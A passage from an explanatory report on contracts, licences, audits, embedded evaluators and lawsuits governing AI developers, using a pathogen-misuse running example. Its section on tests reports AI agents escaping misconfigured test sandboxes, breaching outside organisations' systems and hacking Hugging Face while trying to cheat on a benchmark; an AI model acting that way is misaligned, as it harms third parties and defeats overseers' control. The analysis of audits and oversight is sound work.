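The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one interprets AI-specific licences. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which do not account for such licences, the figure fell to 3.2%. Under the researchers' own rules, excluding conflicts between AI-specific and permissive licences would reduce it to about 5%.

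Many of those conflicts may also be less serious than they appear. Programs that name a model often download it from Hugging Face when they run, so the programmer may not be distributing the model. A permissive licence on the programmer's own code also does not necessarily remove the model's restrictions. The study compared declared licences and did not look for misuse. It is good evidence that people who receive an application often see no sign of the model's restrictions, but it does not show that a third of applications break the law.

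Finding actual misuse is harder. Code scanners can detect a restricted model in a program, but McDuff and colleagues note that they may not show what people do with it. They suggest putting hidden marks in a model or its output to help trace it, and setting up public channels for complaints. Neither would reveal much about a laboratory that works privately and publishes nothing.

### Attempts at enforcement

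In March 2023, after unofficial copies of its first Llama model had spread online, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting them. It gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the notices.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's policy banned military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised. But Meta could not switch off a model it did not host, and suing a foreign military institute would have been impractical. The evidence came from the researchers' academic papers, and Meta would probably never have known without them. Within days of the report, Meta waived the restriction for US national security agencies and their contractors.

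Users may also evade restrictions on hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training a less capable model on a stronger one's output. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions for the same purpose. The figures for accounts and exchanges are Anthropic's own, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

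If the allegations are true, Anthropic had advantages that Meta lacked. It could see the traffic and close the accounts, and whoever opened them had accepted its terms. But closing an account does not recover the output, and a false name makes it harder to identify whom to sue.

A ban on training rival models is also one of the hardest terms to enforce in court. Henderson and Lemley note that American courts may refuse to enforce a licence that suppresses competition, as one did when a software company forbade its licensees to develop competing products for 99 years. Several AI companies also give users any rights the companies have in the output, which makes it harder to object to what users do with it. A pathogen ban does not have these problems, since it does not protect the developer from competitors.

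As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, even though many people had breached such licences by using image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney, however, used California's unfair competition law to sue the owners of websites that made such images with modified open models. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described use restrictions as untested in court.

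### The open-source objection and the reply

The open-source movement holds that people should be free to run software for any purpose, study it, share it and distribute modified versions. A licence that forbids some uses denies the freedom to run software for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, has published a definition of open-source AI based on the same freedoms.

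Opponents of use restrictions also have practical complaints. A programmer who combines several models may have to obey several lists of bans, and some open-source licences do not allow extra restrictions. Vague terms can also discourage honest research. Henderson and Lemley describe how the image company Midjourney threatened to "come find" users who infringed copyright, while researchers were testing whether its model produced infringing images. Midjourney removed the threat after researchers objected.

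McDuff and colleagues reply that RAIL licences are optional and that they do not present them as open source. Without such licences, a small research team that worries about misuse may have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it. One developer interviewed for their 2024 study said the team lacked the expertise and resources to write a licence, and that a standard licence would provide them. They also argue that licences can fill a gap while governments catch up with the technology.

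Developers have switched between restrictive and open-source licences. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, moved from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and back. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence.

The reply is convincing for uses that a respectable company might otherwise consider. A hospital or cloud provider with lawyers will probably read a ban on unsupervised medical advice and obey it, even if no court has ever enforced one. The reply is much less convincing for pathogens, because a licence will not deter someone willing to build a biological weapon, and the developer of a downloadable model has no other way to stop them. Henderson and Lemley would leave statutes to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. If a model could give serious help with a pathogen, the developer should keep it on servers where someone can monitor requests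 and cut off users, and rely on the flow-down clause only as a second safeguard.

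## Securing access, audits and the freedom to report

The developer in the running example cannot see inside the biotechnology firm's laboratory, and the independent assessor sees only what the developer chooses to show it. An access or audit clause gives an inspector the right to inspect directly. Other terms determine whether the inspector, or the company's own staff, may tell anyone what they find.

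### What an access clause must settle

The drafter has to decide what the inspector may see, when, and with how much notice. The clause must also settle who pays, who may publish, and what follows a bad finding. In the running example, the contract could provide:

> 1. At least 30 days before giving the Customer a new model, the Developer must give the Assessor the same version, with and without its safeguards, and the results of its own tests.
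> 2. The Assessor may inspect both companies' records and premises without notice and interview their staff in private. No duty of confidentiality prevents staff from answering.
> 3. The Developer must pay a fixed annual fee to the Institute, which appoints and pays the Assessor.
> 4. The Assessor may publish its report after showing it to both companies for 14 days. They may remove trade secrets and details that would help someone make a pathogen. The Assessor may disclose any removals and explain how they affect the conclusions.
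> 5. If the Assessor finds a breach, or the Customer refuses access, the Developer must suspend the Customer's use of biological design tools within 24 hours.

Surprise visits matter because a company that knows the date can prepare. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German firm, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. PIP hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU rules now require them to visit makers of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years.

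### Government tests before release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

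The public knows these agreements mainly from announcements. CAISI may examine models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. This access is fairly deep, but CAISI's announcement refers only to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release. CAISI also lacks a permanent legal basis, so a later administration could abandon the arrangement.

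The White House finalised a separate voluntary testing framework in August 2026. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the text, the metrics or the starting date. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still unpublished the next month. Unless the terms are published, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept to them.

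Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. The UK government published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are voluntary, not legally binding, and too general to settle the details of access. Developers do supply models, however. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had worked with both governments' institutes. It also gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates.

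Tests of a model's final version can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the misbehaviour behind that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests whether models deceive their developers, so the argument promotes its own expertise, but the point about timing is sound because a developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public gets it.

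### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment that includes working with an outside auditor.

This would be a large change from earlier practice. In June, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) warned readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results.

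On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published. METR obtained better terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

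Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in that tier. So SecureBio, whose subject is closest to the pathogen example, had less freedom to report than METR, at least at first.

**OpenAI.** A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some terms of these agreements. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives the grounds on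 which OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What they may see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams can | Agreed models and periods, including code, training results and intermediate versions | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and records |
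| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything infeasible to share, or that would endanger security or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed list, though Transluce may ask for more |
| Publication | METR's own findings, with narrow redactions | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI may limit the evidence | Transluce's own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

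Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. But it will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it may publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

The limits on conversation may matter most. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule can keep mistaken gossip out of a report, but it also lets the company delay or block an accurate account that no record supports.

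OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that staff help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The terms still fall well short of what Altman promised.

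METR's November reports on Anthropic offer a better test of whether an outsider can publish unwelcome findings. They came from a review that Anthropic had arranged before the September promise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the review, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

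METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a conclusion that a company is unlikely to want from a reviewer.

METR had negotiated a right to disclose redactions, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster,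 which would increase the risks.

That is a real drawback of publication, and it would be even greater for instructions on making a pathogen. But Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments, because the science of these risks is too young. A drafter can partly meet her objection by sending the full evidence to a second independent body that does not compete with the developer.

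### When a test reaches someone else's systems

Tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed cybersecurity test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that a malicious software package made by one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later paused external cyber evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face that July while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

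Both companies acknowledged that their models were involved, but that doesn't settle who should pay. If a contractor set up the test, the developer can blame the contractor for an open network connection, and the contractor can blame the developer for supplying a model without safeguards. The organisation that was broken into has no contract with either and must rely on negligence or computer-misuse law. Public authorities may also act. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

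A test contract should list the systems the model may touch and forbid all others, even those it can reach. The developer and contractor cannot authorise an attack on someone else's computers, so every target's owner must consent. One named party should confirm before each run that the environment is sealed, and should have the power to stop the test. The developer and contractor should both have to keep the test records and warn anyone affected within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.

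Liability to outsiders should normally fall on the developer, which has more money and knows the model best. If a small contractor promises to cover $50 million in losses but has $2 million in assets and insurance, outsiders can recover only $2 million from it. A contractor that ignored an agreed precaution could reimburse the developer.

Investigators need time as well as access after an incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had only six days on site after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

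### Contracts that silence staff

Employees often know about a problem before auditors do, and a contract can stop them from talking. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For some, it was worth millions of dollars.

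Altman apologised within days and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the terms from its exit papers and released former employees from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. But the terms could silence people even if OpenAI never enforced them, since a person with most of their savings at stake may stay quiet to be safe. And because the agreements were secret, the public could not tell which former employees were silent by choice.

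California passed a law in 2025 that limits such contracts. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and may not retaliate against them for reporting. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company who have authority over the employee or the power to fix the problem. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a danger may not be protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

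Journalists and outside evaluators are not on that list of protected recipients. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whichever account of the dismissals is right, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less from frightened staff. This is why paragraph 2 of the draft clause includes a sentence on confidentiality.

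European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, allows public disclosure in limited circumstances, and does not let people sign these rights away.

### A safe harbour for independent researchers

A researcher with no special agreement has to accept the same usage policy as everyone else. To find out whether a model refuses requests for help with pathogens, she has to make such requests, which may break the policy. The developer could then close her account or sue her. People testing Midjourney's image generator could infer this risk from the company's threat to its users.

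*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers, or suspend their accounts, for good-faith research that follows the developer's rules for disclosing flaws. To keep malicious users from posing as researchers, universities or other trusted bodies could approve applicants in advance, or the developer could offer an independent appeal after a suspension.

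A developer should write these promises into its terms of service, because a researcher could rely on them in court more easily than on a blog post. The terms should also protect research that began before any later change. But the developer can waive only its own claims, so it cannot stop a prosecutor, a copyright owner or another company from taking legal action. It should not promise to tolerate tests on other people's systems. For pathogen research, the disclosure rules also need an exception that lets the developer and a public health authority keep dangerous details secret even after the developer has fixed the flaw.

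### Auditors whom the audited company chooses and pays

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to upset the client. The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

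Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The reformed auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. It is also much easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than the danger of an AI model.

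Financial auditing suggests that who pays the auditor is only part of the problem. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, then collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. American companies still pay their own auditors, but Congress responded to the scandal by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, giving independent directors the choice of auditor, and creating a public board to inspect audit firms.

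AI evaluation has few of these protections. Mondaq points out that the White House Accord sets no standards for an auditor's qualifications or independence. Anthropic will pay Accenture, one of its embedded evaluators, and the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected to such commercial ties in an open letter. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compared it to contract work.

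METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, and Transluce takes none for its OpenAI pilot, though the companies supply access and computing. Such evaluators still depend on developers, because they need permission to test unreleased models, and a developer can punish a harsh report by inviting someone else next time. METR's finding about Anthropic's warning threshold shows that an evaluator can still disagree with a developer, but one example does not establish how a less well-known organisation would behave.

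A pool like Gujarat's would only partly suit AI, since few organisations have the expertise and a developer has good reason to check who enters its offices. An outside institute could select the evaluator and pay it from a fixed fee charged to the developer, who could still reject individuals on specific security grounds. Appointments should last several years so that the developer cannot replace an evaluator straight after an unwelcome report.

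## Enforcing an agreement: who can sue, for what and by when

An assessor's report that a company has broken its promise does little good unless someone can act on it. That person needs a right to sue or a power under the contract, a remedy that still helps, and enough time to use it. In the running example, suppose the assessor discovers that the biotechnology firm has begun using the developer's model to design a pathogen.

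### What each remedy can do

The usual remedy is damages, which aim to put the developer in the position it would have been in if the firm had kept its promise. The developer has to prove its loss with reasonable certainty. In this case it may have lost very little, so a court might award only a token sum.

The two companies could avoid having to prove loss by agreeing a sum in advance, say $20 million for each breach. But courts will not enforce agreed damages that amount to a penalty. American courts generally ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, and a developer that expected to lose little would struggle to defend $20 million. English law is more permissive. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, although the operator had lost nothing, because the charge was not out of all proportion to the operator's legitimate interest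 in freeing up spaces. A developer could argue that keeping its models out of weapons work is also a legitimate interest.

An injunction can stop the firm before anyone gets hurt. In an emergency a court can issue one within days, and anyone who disobeys it risks fines or prison. The developer must usually show that it will probably win the case and that money could not repair the harm. American courts also consider the public interest, so a danger to outsiders can help the developer get an injunction, even though that danger is irrelevant to the developer's damages.

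Specific performance is a court order requiring a party to do what it promised. A court might order the developer to hand a model to the assessor, since it could easily tell whether the developer had obeyed. It would be much less willing to order two years of "careful" safety testing, because it would have to keep supervising the work.

The developer can also terminate the contract without going to court, and the terms can allow this on reasonable suspicion. But ending the contract may end the firm's promises about the future, so the drafter should state that the ban continues after termination.

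The firm could also put up security before it gets access. In escrow, a neutral agent holds the firm's money and releases it when a defined event occurs. With a bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay if the firm defaults. American coal companies have had to post bonds since 1977, and regulators can use the money to restore the land if a company abandons its mine.

| Remedy | Can it act before harm occurs? | Main weakness in the pathogen example |
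|---|---|---|
| Damages | No, except as a deterrent | The developer has lost little |
| Agreed damages | No, except as a deterrent | A court may call the sum a penalty |
| Injunction | Yes, if someone learns of the plan in time | It cannot recall a design that the firm has already published |
| Specific performance | Yes, if the promise was to take a precaution | Courts avoid orders that need long supervision |
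| Termination | Yes | The firm keeps what it has saved and can change supplier |
| Escrow or bond | The firm pays in or arranges cover first, but the payout comes after a breach | It ties up money, and the penalty rule may limit what the developer can keep |

### When breach pays

A company that cares only about money will break a contract if it would gain more than it expects to lose in court. Suppose a firm would gain $500 million from forbidden work, the contract caps its liability at $50 million, and there is a 50% chance that the developer discovers the breach and wins in court. The firm's expected loss is 50% of $50 million, or $25 million, so breaking the contract leaves it $475 million better off on average.

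Removing the cap deters the firm only if the developer can prove a loss of more than $1 billion. The result changes with the terms as follows:

| Terms | Average result of breach for the firm |
|---|---|
| Liability capped at $50 million | $475 million gain |
| No cap, and the developer proves a loss of $200 million | $400 million gain |
| No cap, and the developer proves a loss of $1.2 billion | $100 million loss |
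| $50 million cap, plus an injunction before the firm earns anything | $225 million gain |
| The same injunction, with a forfeited bond of $600 million instead of damages | $50 million loss |

An injunction takes away the gain from breach, but only in the half of cases where the developer finds out and wins. If it arrives after the firm has earned half the money, the average gain from breach is still $350 million. Even a prompt injunction leaves the firm a reason to breach, because the firm keeps everything when nobody notices. But stopping the work may matter more to the public than deterring it.

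This calculation leaves out the losses of the people a pathogen might kill. Every figure in the table would be the same whether an outbreak cost them $1 million or $100 billion, because the developer can recover only its own losses. Negligence claims by the victims would raise the firm's expected cost, but only up to the amount it could pay.

Most companies also care about their reputation, and their executives want to avoid prison, so fewer will break their promises than one would expect from the arithmetic alone. Still, a drafter should exclude deliberate breaches of the pathogen ban from any liability cap and back the ban with a bond.

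### Insolvency and insurance

Uncapped liability can still fail to deter a breach if the firm is too small to pay the damages. Suppose a breach raises a firm's assets from $300 million to $800 million but carries a 50% chance that a court will order it to pay $1.2 billion. If the firm could pay in full, its expected cost would be $600 million, and the breach would lose it $100 million on average. Because it can pay only $800 million, its expected cost is $400 million, and the breach gains it $100 million on average. Its owners may do better still by taking the profits out of the firm early, although courts can sometimes recover such payments.

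The firm's lenders may also be paid before victims. If the firm has $300 million left and lenders with security over its assets take $200 million, people with valid claims totalling $10 billion will share the remaining $100 million, or one cent for every dollar they are owed.

Insurance can provide money that the firm lacks. An insurer may also require safeguards, inspect the laboratory and charge careful customers less. But if the premium doesn't depend on how the firm behaves, insurance makes the firm less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Insurers generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and California law forbids them to cover it. If a firm designed a pathogen on purpose, its victims would probably get no insurance money.

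Congress requires American reactor operators to carry $500 million of private insurance against nuclear accidents for each site and to contribute to an industry pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. Two companies cannot create a pool like this by contract, but their contract can require the firm to carry a minimum amount of insurance and show the developer its policy, including the exclusions.

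### Musk v. OpenAI

The best-known attempt to enforce an AI company's founding promises, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, failed because the court found that he had sued too late. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could pay investors up to 100 times their money, with any further profit going to the nonprofit (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*).

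In February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court for breach of a "founding agreement". He alleged that the founders had agreed to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, develop AGI for humanity's benefit and share the technology openly unless safety required otherwise. He had no single signed contract and relied on emails and OpenAI's incorporation papers. OpenAI denied that any founding agreement existed. Musk withdrew the suit that June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court in August.

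In March 2025 the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring before trial. The company had completed it by the time the trial began in April 2026, so a win for Musk would have meant undoing the restructuring, which is much harder than preventing it.

Two claims against OpenAI and its leaders reached the jury. One was breach of charitable trust, which means using assets given for a charitable purpose in some other way. The other was unjust enrichment, which lets a court take back a benefit that would be unfair to keep, even if nobody broke a contract. Musk also accused Microsoft of assisting the breach of trust. Murray and Andhov write that the verdict covered a founding contract too, but the ruling quoted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) names only charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The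 disagreement may be about labels, since California courts often treat unjust enrichment as "quasi-contract".

Charitable trust law suited Musk's argument better than contract law did, because a donor who proves a broken promise has usually lost no more than the gift. Musk had donated $38 million. His damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to those donations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), to remove Sam Altman from the board.

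A statute of limitations sets how long someone has to sue. The limit for breach of charitable trust was three years, so Musk's August 2024 suit was late if the claim had arisen before August 2021. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives later cut-off dates for the other two counts, August 2022 and November 2021.

Musk argued that the breach was completed, or that he learned of it, only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to decide the question before trial, because it depended on disputed facts.

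After three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May 2026 and found that Musk had brought all his claims too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether its leaders had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. OpenAI maintained that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. Its lawyer argued that the timing was a matter of substance because Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor.

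Musk said he would appeal. According to Goldman, the judge suggested that this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. In late July, International Business Times Australia reported an appeal in a separate trade secrets case brought by Musk's company xAI, but on the charity case it reported only that he intended to appeal.

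The verdict shows the risk of waiting to sue when the other side may be abandoning a promise gradually. OpenAI changed in stages. Musk had a reason to wait at each one, and OpenAI could later argue that he had waited too long. A party generally has four years to sue over a breach of a written contract in California and six in England, but even six years may be too short if the harm takes a decade to appear. Someone who discovers a possible breach while still negotiating can ask for a standstill agreement, in which the other side promises not to count the time spent on talks towards the deadline.

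Murray and Andhov concluded from the case that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit duties. Musk's circumstances were unusual, because he ran a competing company and had been free to sue for years. But few private donors could pay for a case like this, and those who can may have motives of their own. California's attorney general declined to join the suit in April 2025, and his office said it did not see how Musk's action served the state's public interest (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

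### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

While Musk's suit was pending, OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could enforce its duties without having given it money. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state.

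OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its business. After the two officials intervened, it kept the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains these terms, among others:

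- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the corporation's mission.
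- Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and OpenAI must reimburse reasonable costs of reviewing the changes that require notice.
- Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing.

The notice period is probably the most useful of these for enforcement. It would give the attorney general three weeks to seek an injunction before a change took effect, whereas Musk sued years after the events he complained of. The state also has a signed document, so it does not have to prove what the founders meant in their emails.

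But the memorandum specifies no penalty for a breach and gives no outsider a right to sue. It promises the nonprofit control only while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The safety committee's power over the corporation's decisions rests partly on a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation. The two must send the attorney general a copy of this contract and any important amendments, but the memorandum does not require his consent to them.

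Critics disagreed about how much the officials had achieved. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions across the two states and called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

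Outsiders could only ask the officials to act. During the Musk trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement because of evidence from the trial (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026), but he had no duty to do so.

When the deal was new, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said her office would monitor OpenAI quarterly and that she would sue if necessary (Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025)). A year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, her department served the company with an investigative subpoena (Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

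California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the corporation. It makes one claim under the state's unfair competition law and another for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community. It does not claim breach of the memorandum.

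One likely reason is that the memorandum deals mainly with corporate control and the release of models, while the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. The statutes also provide remedies that the memorandum lacks. California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

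The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Surrender of profits alone would not deter a company that expected to gain $500 million and had a 50% chance of being held liable, since it would still keep $250 million on average. It would take penalties for 200,000 violations to cancel that remaining gain, a number that is more plausible if the court counts each person whom OpenAI misled about safety. The order to change OpenAI's practices would probably do more to prevent harm.

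The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Florida's attorney general sought an earlier remedy, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

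Public officers have conflicting interests too. The California memorandum begins with statements about the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that AI investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but another attorney general might not have.

### Letting an outsider enforce the contract

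A third-party beneficiary clause is a partial answer to privity, because the outsider it names can enforce the contract when the parties have no wish to. In the running example, the institute that appoints the assessor is a suitable choice:

> 1. The Institute may enforce the ban on pathogen design against the Customer as if it were a party. It may seek an injunction but not damages.
> 2. The Developer and the Customer may not waive or change the ban, or this clause, without the Institute's written consent.
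> 3. The Customer must certify to the Institute every January that it has kept the ban. Each false certificate is a separate breach.
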